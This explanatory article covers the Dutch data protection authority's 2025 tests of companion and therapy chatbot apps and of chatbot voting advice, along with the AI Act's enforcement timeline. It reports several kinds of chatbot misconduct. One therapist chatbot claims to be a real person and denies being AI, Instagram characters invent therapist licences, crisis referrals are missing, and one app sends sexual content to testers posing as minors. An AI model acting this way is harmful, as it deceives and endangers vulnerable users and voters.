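# Monique Verdier and the Dutch data protection authority's warnings about AI chatbots for companionship, therapy and voting advice

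## Monique Verdier, the AP and its powers over AI chatbots

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, issued two public warnings about AI chatbots in 2025. The first, in February, was about apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or therapist. The AP had tested nine of them and found most unreliable and some damaging, according to DutchNews.nl's *Companion, therapy chatbots can be "addictive and damaging"* (2025). In October, eight days before a general election, the AP warned voters not to ask chatbots how to vote, because the four it had tested gave a skewed picture of the parties.

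Monique Verdier is the AP's vice-chair. The board has a chair and two other members, and under its rules the chair appoints one of the two as vice-chair (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). Some press reports wrongly call Verdier the chair. Aleid Wolfsen held that post for ten years, until Geert Potjewijd succeeded him on 1 August 2026. Potjewijd is a lawyer who had defended TikTok and Uber, among others, and critics doubted that he was the right person to supervise such companies. In May 2026, DutchNews.nl's *Big tech lawyer to chair Dutch privacy watchdog AP* (2026) identified Verdier as deputy chair and reported that she welcomed his appointment, saying that he "literally brings the outside world in".

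Verdier was on the board before the AP had any special task in AI. Early in 2021 she, Wolfsen and the third member, Katja Mur, wrote in a foreword for the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that people with a privacy complaint had to wait half a year, and that independent researchers thought the organisation should grow from 184 to 470 full-time posts to do its legal work properly. In the annual report for 2022 (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023), the same three announced that 2023 would be, among other things, the year of algorithm supervision, and again asked for more money and people. The whole board made both statements, so they represent the AP's position rather than Verdier's own programme.

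### Enforcement and coordination

The AP's older task is to enforce data protection law, above all the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Under this law it can investigate an organisation, order it to change what it does, and fine it. In 2024 it fined Uber €290 million, its highest fine ever, for unlawfully sending drivers' data to the United States. The same law covers algorithms that process personal data. Since 2024 the AP has kept the Dutch tax administration under intensified supervision, and in 2025 it examined the grounds for the more than one hundred models that help officials select tax returns for closer checks. For a large part of the selection criteria, officials had relied on general experience or had not recorded their reasons. The AP urged the tax administration to draw up a plan to bring the models into line with the law.

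The AP's powers over chatbots are limited in two ways. First, the GDPR protects personal data, and a chatbot can give a voter a distorted picture of the parties without breaking any rule about personal data. Second, when a company operates across the EU, the privacy authority of the country where it has its main European office takes the lead. For many large American technology companies, that country is Ireland. European law on online platforms works in much the same way. When the digital rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in 2025 over the timelines of Instagram and Facebook, the AP and the consumer authority ACM could not have stepped in, because Meta has its European seat in Ireland and enforcement was up to the Irish regulator and the European Commission.

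Since January 2023 the AP has also coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI in the Netherlands. This role does not give it the power to impose fines. The AP looks for risks that affect multiple sectors, advises the government, and brings together the many supervisors who deal with AI in their own fields. On 2 October 2025 the AP and one of these supervisors, the ACM, published a joint opinion about customer-service chatbots, which they said often give poor or inaccurate answers, as bz.nl's *AP and ACM concerned about AI chatbots* (2025) reported.

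The AP's Directie Coördinatie Algoritmes (DCA), the directorate for the coordination of algorithms, does this work. Twice a year it writes the RAN, a report on the risks and effects of AI and algorithms in the Netherlands. The fourth edition, which the AP summarised in *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025), had chapters on fundamental rights, policy and AI literacy, and reported the AP's test of the nine apps. The voting test appeared in a special issue of the RAN. The AP therefore issued both warnings in its coordinating role. It described what was wrong, called on the providers to fix it and told users to be careful, but it did not penalise any company or order any to act.

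A regulator can test a few chatbots and publish a warning within weeks, in time for an election, whereas a fine requires an investigation, a breach of a particular rule and a decision that will survive in court. But a provider may ignore a warning. On the eve of Potjewijd's first day, two of the AP's allies, Bits of Freedom and Amnesty International, told him in their *Welkomstbrief aan de nieuwe voorzitter van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2026) that they hoped the AP would put more effort into enforcement in general.

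Each RAN also contains a scorecard on which the AP rates nine conditions for keeping AI under control, from "on course" to "insufficient progress". One condition is that supervisors have the legal framework and powers they need. The AP rated this as on course in February 2025 and as needing attention by the summer. It lowered the rating to insufficient progress in the sixth edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). The AP has a stake in this matter, since the missing powers are largely its own, but the cabinet's timetable, described below, supports the latest rating.

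### How a chatbot produces an answer

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. The model splits the user's message into fragments of words, converts them to numbers and uses these to calculate a probability for every fragment that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves an element of chance, so the same question can get different answers.

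The calculations depend on billions of numbers, called weights. In training, a computer adjusts the weights little by little so that the model gets better at predicting its training text. The company then trains the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which gives the chatbot its manner and its habit of declining certain requests. No one writes a rule such as "recommend party X to people who want lower taxes". A tendency to do this may come from the original text or the later ratings, in which case it is spread over the weights along with everything else the model has learned. It may also come from hidden instructions that the company places before every conversation, or from a web page that the chatbot has just looked up.

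A chatbot will usually give reasons for its advice if a user asks. But the model generates the explanation the same way it generated the advice, as a likely continuation of the conversation, and the explanation may have little to do with the calculation that produced the advice. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps can be informative, but they are not a complete record of the calculation either.

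A supervisor is not much better placed. It can put many questions to a chatbot from the outside and look for a pattern in the answers, as the AP did in its voting test. Such a pattern can show that the advice is skewed, but not why, or whether anybody meant it to be. In the sixth RAN, the AP called it impossible to find out why a voter gets a particular piece of advice, and contrasted this with the established voting aids, which voters, researchers and journalists can check for themselves. "Impossible" is about right for a voter or an outside authority, but a little too strong for the developers, who have the weights and can trace parts of the calculation. Still, they too are far from being able to fully explain a single answer.

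### The AI Act: what applies now

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the companies that build and offer AI systems and on the organisations that use them, so it does not depend on anyone explaining an individual answer. The rules are stricter for systems that pose greater risks. The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from offering AI that manipulates or deceives people, or exploits their vulnerabilities, in ways that cause considerable harm. The AP cited this ban that month in its chapter on chatbot apps. EU lawmakers have since added bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

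High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements such as those on data quality and risk management. A system can be high-risk in two ways. First, it may be a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs an outside inspection under EU law, as certain medical devices do. A mental health app could fall under the rules if it counts as such a device. Second, its use may be among the roughly thirty that the Act lists in eight areas, from education to law enforcement. The list for one area, justice and democratic processes, includes systems intended to influence how people vote. Whether a general chatbot is "intended" for this is open to argument, because its maker offers it for any task.

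None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products. The AP had argued against a pause because companies would feel less urgency to prepare, but it did not dispute that preparations were behind. Many countries had not yet appointed or funded their supervisors, and only one of about ten technical standards that companies would need was ready for public consultation in the autumn of 2026.

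The transparency duties do apply. Since 2 August 2026, people who deal directly with a chatbot must be able to tell that they are talking to AI. This was not yet binding when the AP tested the friendship and therapy apps. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, sound and images in a form that software can detect. For systems on the market before August, this duty began on 2 December 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

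### Who enforces it

The European Commission enforces the AI Act for the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. It began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (Monterie, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*, 2026), and the Omnibus expanded the role of its AI Office (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The Act leaves nearly all other enforcement to national authorities, but those in the Netherlands do not yet formally have that role.

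The cabinet set out its plan for supervising the AI Act in April 2026, in the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026). It wants ten supervisors, most of them working in fields they already know. The health inspectorate, for instance, would supervise medical devices, and the financial authorities would supervise banks and insurers. The AP would supervise the transparency duties, most of the high-risk areas and all the banned practices except manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities by financial institutions, which would go to the financial markets authority. The AP would share the coordination with the RDI, the inspectorate for digital infrastructure. Within the AP, supervision of the AI Act would be separate from privacy work and have equal standing. One board member would be responsible for it, and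 every decision under the Act would need that member's consent.

All this requires a Dutch implementing law. After public consultation, the bill has to go to the Council of State for advice and then through both houses of parliament, and the cabinet will submit it only once it has found all the money. The cabinet knew the law would be late and accepted the delay so that it could be designed carefully. It added that companies must obey the Act in the meantime, since an EU regulation applies directly. In the Tweede Kamer's *Inbreng verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2026), the JA21 party asked which powers supervisors could use in the interim and how the cabinet would prevent a gap in enforcement. The VVD asked whether the Commission might start proceedings against the Netherlands, and the PRO group worried that the Commission's own supervision of the biggest models would be open to lobbying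 and American political pressure.

In *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s.*, a motion of 17 November 2026, El Boujdaini and Kathmann (2026) and a third member stated that the government had still reserved no money for supervisors of the AI Act from 2028 onwards, and asked it to work out how much the supervisors need. The AP's general budget is also shrinking. It will have €56.8 million in 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026, and says it needs €100 million, according to Monterie (2026), in *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht*. So for now, the AP can act against a chatbot company under the GDPR if the company mishandles personal data and the case falls within Dutch jurisdiction. On friendship, therapy and voting advice as such, it can only test chatbots, publish its findings and issue warnings, as it did in 2025.

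## The February 2025 test of nine friendship and therapy apps

The fourth RAN, dated 12 February 2025, covered two kinds of chatbot app. A companion app imitates a relationship of trust by letting the user talk to a character, who may be a friend, partner or therapist. A mental health app comes with a promise to improve the user's mental health. The two overlap, because people also take their troubles to companion characters, and the AP tested both together.

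The market for AI chatbots was growing fast. People worldwide downloaded them from app stores about 630 million times in the first eight months of 2024, according to market data in *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico’s Nederland*. At that pace, the year's total would be around 945 million. These figures cover all AI chatbots, so they are a poor measure of how many people confide in one.

### How the AP tested the apps

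The AP tested nine of the most popular apps that app stores offered as virtual friends, therapists or life coaches. Choosing popular apps was sensible, since a fault in a widely used app reaches more people. The AP did not name the apps, according to IO+'s *AI chatbots jeopardize human connection* (2025). As a result, users could not find out whether their app was among the nine, and nobody outside the AP could repeat the test on the same products.

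Testers held conversations with the chatbots and judged the replies on transparency and consistency, reactions to mental health problems, and responses in moments of crisis. At least one conversation took place in English in October 2024. The AP also found the apps' Dutch weaker than their English.

In the AP's example conversation, dated 21 October 2024, a tester asked a therapist character in a companion app whether it was a person. The chatbot falsely replied that it was a "100% real live person" and asked why the tester would think otherwise. When the tester asked directly whether it was an AI chatbot, it denied this and again asked the reason for the doubt.

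A chatbot can claim to be human without anyone having programmed it to do so. A companion app typically gives its language model instructions that describe a character, and the model then generates replies that character would be likely to give. If the character is a human therapist, the likely reply to "are you a person?" is yes. To prevent this, the provider has to add an instruction or a filter that overrides the role. An app may also say it is AI in one conversation and deny it in the next.

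Journalists found much the same on Instagram, where users can build their own characters with Meta's AI Studio. When a reporter pressed therapist characters for their credentials, they gave made-up licence numbers, practices and degrees, according to 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists*. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two consumer organisations, gives a later and subtler American example, in which a chatbot therapist wrote "I've lived pieces of this too". This implies that the chatbot has lived a human life but doesn't say so directly, so a tester who only asks "are you a person?" would miss it.

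In the second area, the AP judged how the chatbots replied when a user talked about mental problems. The chatbots missed nuances, and some of their replies were inappropriate or even dangerous. This part of the test depends most on the testers' judgement, since two psychologists can disagree about whether a reply was too blunt or too soothing. The AP gave its verdict on the nine apps as a group and did not rank them.

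The crisis test had a simpler criterion: whether the chatbot pointed the user to official help, which in the Netherlands includes the suicide prevention line 113. Testers presented each chatbot with a remark that hinted at a crisis, an action that hinted at one, and an explicit statement of one, and the AP recorded yes or no for each. The apps hardly ever referred the user to help. Hints are difficult for both people and software to recognize, but even a crude filter that looks for certain words would catch many explicit statements.

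A yes-or-no score is crude, because an app could pass by adding a telephone number to a harmful answer, or fail with a careful and kind reply that lacked a referral. Requiring a referral is still a fair minimum. A provider that offers a "therapist" to the public can expect some users to be in danger, and a referral takes almost no work to build in.

### Causes, and the question of intimate data

The AP gave several reasons for these results, one of them commercial. The apps use techniques to keep users online, which can make them addictive, and many providers earn money from subscriptions and extras such as outfits for the user's avatar. DutchNews.nl reported that in some therapy apps a paywall appeared halfway through a conversation. A person who has just begun to talk about something painful is in a bad position to decide whether to pay.

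Sales tricks are only part of what draws people to these apps. Margot van der Goot, a communication scientist who studies the emotional bond between people and chatbots, says in the University of Amsterdam's *Your best friend ChatGPT* (2025) that a chatbot is always friendly, available and affirming. It never interrupts or gets angry. Lonely people can find this pleasant and feel understood. The same qualities make it hard to build an app that comforts people without also encouraging them to keep using it.

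People who become attached to a chatbot can also be hurt when its app shuts down. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* describes a man called Mike, who lost his chatbot companion Anne when the app Soulmate closed in 2023 and told a researcher he was heartbroken. One case cannot establish how common dependency is, but it does show a risk that a test of individual replies would miss.

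A second cause, in the AP's view, was that developers had trained the underlying models mainly on English text, which made the answers in Dutch worse. This is plausible for missed nuances, since a Dutch idiom or understatement might mislead a model. It cannot explain everything the AP found, because the "real person" conversation was in English. The third cause fits that conversation much better, because the providers had designed characters that hide that they are machines, so that users may forget they are talking to one.

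Users tell these apps about their health, their families and their state of mind. The Dutch campaign group Privacy First notes that such conversations often contain special categories of personal data, such as health data, for which the GDPR sets strict conditions, and that they give profit-seeking companies access to this data.

Aleid Wolfsen, the chair at the time, spoke for the AP in February 2025. He said that the apps had to make clear that users were not talking to a real person, and that privacy law required them to be open about what happened to sensitive information. Shortly before he left the AP, he told the *Reformatorisch Dagblad*, "People throw their whole lives into chatbots and never get it back", as quoted in Drimble's *Vertrekkend AP-baas Aleid Wolfsen* (2026). Verdier shared responsibility for the February warning as a board member, and she spoke for the AP on voting advice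 eight months later.

### Do the apps help or harm?

The AP tested nine apps in 2024 and examined their responses. The results support the claim that popular apps gave unreliable and sometimes dangerous answers. The AP did not follow any users, so it could not measure how many people the apps had harmed or helped. Evidence on the extent of the harm is mixed.

In a 2025 survey of about 1,500 people aged 16 to 34 by the opinion panel 3Vraagt, one in ten used AI for help with mental problems, according to Kruin-Fris in *AI gebruiken als psycholoog een slim idee*. Nicolette de Boer reported that about 1,000 of the 1,300 young people questioned by the public broadcaster NOS had at some time discussed personal problems with a chatbot. The wording may explain much of the gap, since personal problems include things like an argument with a friend, which few would call a mental problem.

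MIND, the Dutch umbrella organisation for people with mental health problems and those close to them, polled its Instagram followers. Over a third had talked to generative AI about their mental health, and nearly half of those found it helpful, according to MIND's *Generatieve AI bij psychische klachten*. People who follow a mental health organisation are not representative of the population.

In the magazine Interconnected, MIND's policy adviser Juliët Holtschlag describes its research on the help that users get from AI. Of these users, 78% said that AI helped them organise their thoughts, 59% saw it as a calm listener and 54% said that it helped them understand and regulate their emotions. One used it to apply what they had learned in therapy. Their complaints overlap with the AP's. Participants found that AI missed nuances and told them what they wanted to hear unless they asked for criticism,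 and many worried about their data. A few said that conversations with AI had deepened dark thoughts or made them lonelier.

Reported helpfulness is weak evidence of a clinical effect, because people may feel better after any conversation or with time. Trials can separate these effects from those of the treatment. In 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College published a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had built for treatment and trained on dialogues written for that purpose. Of about 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of an eating disorder, half used Therabot for four weeks while the rest waited. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% among users, clearly more than in the waiting group.

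The result is impressive, but a waiting list is easy to outperform because people on it receive nothing. The researchers also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a message raised safety concerns, whereas the apps in the AP's test had no trial staff to do this. In KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*, Charlotte Blease, who specialises in the design of such trials, goes further. She sees no good evidence that chatbots work, and blames the American medicines regulator for not telling companies how to test them. Her view of the evidence is too sweeping if it includes Therabot, but reasonable for most of the chatbots on sale. In the same article, researchers describe companion chatbots as "consistently poor" at managing crises, which agrees with the AP's findings.

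Some experts would accept chatbots as an addition to treatment. Paul Marsden of the British Psychological Society takes this position on Replika, a companion app with millions of users that also offers coaching and a diary. In DIT's *Persoonlijke gesprekken met AI-chatbots*, a Dutch psychiatrist who researches chatbots at Amsterdam UMC advised people not to use them for personal problems yet, because too little research exists and they are not approved medical devices. The two positions are close, since Marsden's concerns patients in treatment, who have a therapist who may notice when a chatbot's advice goes wrong. The people most likely to rely on a chatbot alone are those who cannot get or afford a therapist. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) describes this group as turning to chatbots.

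Some users of these products have come to serious harm, though it is hard to prove what caused it. A Belgian man ended his life after conversations on Chai, a rival of Replika, and his widow is convinced that the chatbot urged him to do so. Several families of teenagers have made similar allegations about other services. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* compares these cases with research in which many users benefited from the companionship, and notes that little is known about the long-term effects. A handful of deaths among millions of users is not enough to calculate a rate of harm, but the deaths still matter even if many other users are satisfied.

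The test's age is another limitation. Providers have replaced the models of 2024 several times, so the results may no longer hold for any of the nine apps. Tests from 2026 suggest that the products now differ widely. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), an American assessment of three apps used by teenagers, rated the overall risk of Sonar "minimal", Alongside "low" and Wysa "unacceptable". Wysa has six million users and admits them from the age of 13. In the assessment, it sent sexual content to testers posing as 13-year-olds and celebrated behaviour typical of eating disorders. Common Sense Media looks specifically at risks to minors, so an adult might rate the apps differently. Even so, the results vary too much to support a general verdict on "therapy apps". Safer products are evidently possible, but newer technology alone has not made the others safe.

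The AP did not test the chatbots that young people use most. According to Augeo's *De invloed van AI-chatbots op mentaal welzijn van jongeren* (2026), a factsheet for Dutch professionals, young people who feel stressed, lonely or low mainly go to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. These chatbots were not developed for mental support, and most lack robust safety protocols for therapy. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A small difference in how reliably such a widely used chatbot refers people to help therefore matters more than the failings of a minor companion app.

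### The cabinet's answer

The AP had asked for more research into the risks, limits and possibilities of chatbots in therapy, and for AI content and conversations that users can recognise as AI. On 23 April 2025 the MP Barbara Kathmann requested a response from the cabinet (Tweede Kamer, *Commissie-regeling van werkzaamheden commissie Digitale Zaken*, 2025). Eddie van Marum, state secretary in a caretaker government, responded on 21 August (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025).

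On transparency, Van Marum referred to the AI Act, which had required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for supervisors since 2 August 2025. Its duties for chatbots would follow a year later. He announced no Dutch measure for the months in between.

He agreed with the AP that the privacy risks were great, because chatbots invite people to share very personal information. But his remedy was to set clear conditions when the government itself buys or develops generative AI. This may protect citizens who use a municipal chatbot, though it does nothing for the people the AP had written about, who download virtual therapists from app stores.

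According to the letter, nobody was then researching therapeutic guidance in mental health care specifically. The health ministry was subsidising a consortium of hospitals and one mental health institution to validate language models. This work could help hospitals decide which models to trust, but it was unlikely to answer the AP's questions about addiction and the reliability of commercial apps, whose users are mostly outside any institution's care.

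### What European law requires of these apps

Deception, as in the "real person" conversation, is only the first condition of the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The technique must also seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. A supervisor would need to show, for instance, that a user put off seeing a doctor because he believed he already had a human therapist. Because harm need only be reasonably likely, the supervisor would not have to wait until somebody is hurt. The AP's crisis results could form part of such a case, but would not be enough on their own.

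A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, and it also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The vulnerability must come from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Children clearly qualify, and a serious mental illness may count as a disability. Loneliness, which companion apps mainly cater for, is less certain to qualify.

The duty of disclosure, which has applied since August 2026, is easier to enforce because it requires no proof of harm. Users must be told that they are talking to an AI by the start of their first conversation, unless this is obvious. An app that behaved like the one from October 2024 and carried no notice would be in breach. The rule is less clear when an app shows a notice on the first day but its character denies being a machine three weeks later. Such an app arguably complies with the wording of the rule,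 even though the denial defeats its purpose.

A notice also leaves the rest of an app's design unchanged. In a study with students at Sciences Po, the European consumer organisation BEUC tested Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026) identifies gaps in EU law and lists the features that create a lasting bond: memory, the mirroring of feelings, human-like design and constant availability. All four can create that bond even when users know that the friend is software. In Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility*, legal researchers from Maastricht and Dresden call for stronger supervision of AI characters that people use for their mental health. Medical device law covers some apps, but it depends largely on the purpose the maker states, so a company can often avoid it by marketing its app as a friend instead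 of a treatment.

Privacy law has so far had more effect. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, the Californian company Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, out of concern for minors and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, without having to prove that Replika gave bad advice or made anyone ill. The company had not established a legal basis for using people's data, its privacy notice was inadequate, and it had no means of checking ages even though it said minors could not use the app.

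The AP enforces the same privacy law. A company without an office in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act for the people in its own country. In February 2025, the AP could have opened an investigation like the Italian one into what such a company's app does with the intimate data that Wolfsen was worried about.

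## The October 2025 test of voting advice from four chatbots

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, and published the results on 21 October 2025, eight days before the election for the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The AP later explained in the sixth RAN that the media had reported that voters were asking chatbots for advice and getting slanted, random or incorrect answers. The test used two voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, as the standard for comparison, so its results depend partly on how those aids work.

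### How StemWijzer and Kieskompas match a voter with parties

Both voting aids ask the voter to respond to about 30 policy statements. A program then compares the answers with every party's positions on those statements and calculates which parties are closest. The calculation is ordinary arithmetic and does not use a language model, so the same answers always give the same result.

In StemWijzer, the voter agrees or disagrees with each statement, or chooses neither, and can give extra weight to the statements that matter most. The parties supply their own positions, with short explanations for the voter to read. If a voter gives no statement extra weight and matches party A on 21 of 30 statements and party B on 20, A scores 70% and B 67%. One different answer could reverse the order, so it makes sense to compare the top few parties and look at the statements on which they differ.

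Kieskompas users respond to statements on a five-point scale, from complete agreement to complete disagreement. Its researchers derive the parties' positions from election programmes and other public statements, and the result includes a map with an economic left-right axis and a progressive-conservative axis. Because the voting aids use different statements, scales and calculations, they can rank different parties first for the same person.

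The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) maintained in its press release about the test, *AP warns* (2025), that StemWijzer and Kieskompas do not give voting advice, only information about where parties stand and which ones best fit the user's preferences. This distinction is rather thin, since many users will read a list with one party at the top as advice. A more important difference from the chatbots is that with these tools, anyone can look up a party's position on a statement and recalculate the result.

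The communication scientist Bregje Holleman reports in Utrecht University's *Hulp bij de stemhulp* that users of voting aids feel better informed and are more likely to vote. Other studies of turnout have had less consistent results.

### How the AP carried out the test

The AP built voter profiles from the statements in the two voting aids. Each profile was a set of answers that matched one party's positions, so the AP knew which party should rank first. It gave the profiles to the chatbots, asked each for the top three parties to vote for, and checked whether the advice matched the party behind the profile. It also plotted the advice on a map of the political landscape to see in which direction the chatbots had moved the voter.

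Press accounts differ on how many profiles the AP used. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check*, an article for Euronews, gives 200 for each party in parliament, which would make 3,000, since fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500. Both figures could be right if the AP made 100 profiles per party from each voting aid, or 1,500 per aid, but this is a guess. Neither the AP's press release nor its summary in the sixth RAN gives a number.

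The discrepancy matters little for the main result. Even if the AP had collected only 1,500 answers in all, chance would shift a figure of 56% by no more than about 2.5 percentage points either way. The choice of profiles matters more. The AP used invented voters with complete sets of answers, which are much easier to score than real voters but gave the chatbots more information than many voters would. A real voter may type two sentences about rent and immigration and ask which party to vote for.

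### What the chatbots recommended

In over 56% of cases, the chatbots' top-ranked party was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, the alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, which the AP's press release did not name, the figure was over 80%. If all four counted equally, the other three averaged about 48%, so that chatbot alone doesn't explain the pattern.

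The chatbots put the PVV first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA first in 25%, according to DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). Both figures were probably rounded down. The chatbots put D66, the SP, the VVD and the PvdD first much less often. They almost never put the CDA, BBB, SGP or DENK first, even when the profile exactly matched the party's views.

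The AP called this a vacuum-cleaner effect. The chatbots mostly directed progressive left-wing profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and conservative right-wing profiles to the PVV, and they hardly ever recommended a party in the centre. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien noted that the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although it is a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage.

### How many first choices were wrong

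The AP's percentages are enough to calculate a minimum for how often the chatbots picked the wrong party, though they do not show this rate directly. If 15 parties had the same number of profiles each, the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA would be the right answer for 2 of every 15 profiles, or about 13%. The chatbots named one of these two parties first in at least 56% of cases. Even if they matched every PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA profile correctly, at least about 43% of all first choices (56 − 13) would have been wrong.

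At least about 43 in 100 first choices were therefore wrong. The real number was probably higher, because this calculation treats all the remaining answers as correct. For the chatbot that named the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA in over 80% of cases, the minimum is about 67 in 100. About half of the profiles built for the other 13 parties (43 out of 87) were given one of those two parties.

The calculation assumes that the profiles were divided equally among the parties, which the Euronews account of 200 per party supports. It also assumes that the AP counted every profile equally and left out few cases, such as those where a chatbot refused to answer. This is likely but not certain, since the published summaries do not mention refusals. Finally, it assumes that "wrong" means the chatbot's first choice was not the party for which the AP had built the profile.

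This last definition is strict. Recommending GroenLinks-PvdA to a supporter of the PvdD, the animal rights party, is a smaller mistake than recommending the PVV to a Christian democrat, but each counts as one error. The chatbot may also have listed the right party second or third. The figure of 43 therefore measures how often the chatbots missed the best match, but not how far off they were.

The test's error rate also doesn't apply directly to the real electorate, because real voters are not evenly spread over 15 parties. In the election that followed, the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA together won just under 30% of the vote. If the chatbots misdirect about half of the voters for the other parties, the minimum error rate among actual voters would be closer to a third, which is still far too high for a voting aid.

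### Why the advice was skewed

The AP said the bias was not deliberate, as AFP reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025). It attributed the faults to the way chatbots work. A chatbot draws on training data that nobody outside the company can check and on web pages that may be wrong or out of date, rather than calculating a match as a voting aid does.

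Joost van der Burgt, the AP's project manager, gave Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien a more specific explanation. If someone's views are clearly on one side, a model may pick the party that seems a safe choice for that side, or it may fail to distinguish between parties that agree on most issues. Both are plausible for the CDA, which has neighbours on either side. They are less plausible for the SGP, an orthodox Protestant party, or DENK, which mainly represents Dutch people with a migration background, because a model should be able to recognise their distinctive programmes. Perhaps there is simply less text about them. But then JA21, which has a short history, should have done badly too, unless recent news about its rise in the polls made up for that. The AP's test can't show which of these explanations is right.

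The conclusion that the bias was not deliberate is also an inference, but a reasonable one. Four competing companies, three American and one French, are unlikely to have agreed to promote both Wilders and his main left-wing opponent. The gap between the worst chatbot and the others suggests that a company's design choices affect the size of the bias, and a company can be responsible for those choices even if it had no political aim.

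### Verdier's argument

Monique Verdier argued from these results that the chatbots often recommend a party that does not fit the voter best, and that voters may follow the advice without knowing that it is skewed. She said this affects "a cornerstone of democracy: the integrity of free and fair elections". She concluded that voters should not use chatbots for voting advice and that providers should prevent such use.

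The test strongly supports the claim that the advice is skewed, because the CDA almost never came first for profiles that matched its positions exactly. If Kieskompas misjudged a party's position, the AP might have marked a correct answer as wrong, but such errors would be scattered over many parties and statements and can't explain the CDA result. Voting aids are still a disputable standard, since their makers decide which 30 issues count and another selection can favour other parties. They also suit people who choose a party by its policies, and do little for those who vote for a leader they trust or to keep another party out of government.

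The AP tested invented voters rather than real ones, so it is harder to say whether voters would fail to notice mistakes. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) supports Verdier here, warning that chatbots can misrepresent a party's position and present the result as objective truth. Some mistakes are still easy to spot, and a lifelong Christian democrat who gets the PVV as a first choice will probably conclude that the chatbot is unreliable. A voter hesitating between two left-wing parties has no such warning and is also the most likely to ask a chatbot. The same article reports that many Dutch people are concerned about AI and elections, so some may discount what a chatbot tells them.

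The weakest step in the argument is the one from skewed advice to damaged elections. For votes to change, people have to ask a chatbot, get a recommendation they would not have reached alone, and act on it. Before the election, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research project on algorithms in society, reported on a survey in which about one in ten Dutch people said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, though people do not always do what they tell a survey. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cited figures showing that 5% of all Dutch people, and 11% of those aged 18 to 34, used chatbots for news. Neither figure measures how many people followed a chatbot's advice, and no one has measured an effect of the advice on votes.

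An effect on votes is more plausible because many voters decide late. About 40% choose a party only in the last few days or on election day, according to *Veelstemmig*, a report by the Dutch national election study (NKO). They have little time to check what they hear.

The election result shows no sign that the chatbots' skew towards the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had a large effect. The PVV fell from 37 seats to 26 and GroenLinks-PvdA from 25 to 20. D66, which the chatbots put first much less often than these two favourites, became the largest party, with help from late deciders. The CDA, which the chatbots almost never recommended, rose from 5 seats to 18. The two favourites might still have lost slightly more without the chatbots.

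An effect too small for most surveys to detect could still decide which party finishes first in a close race. D66 beat the PVV by only about 30,000 votes out of more than ten million. If a tenth of voters had asked a chatbot and one in twenty of those had changed their vote as a result, over 50,000 votes would have moved, though between many parties. The one-in-twenty figure is invented for illustration.

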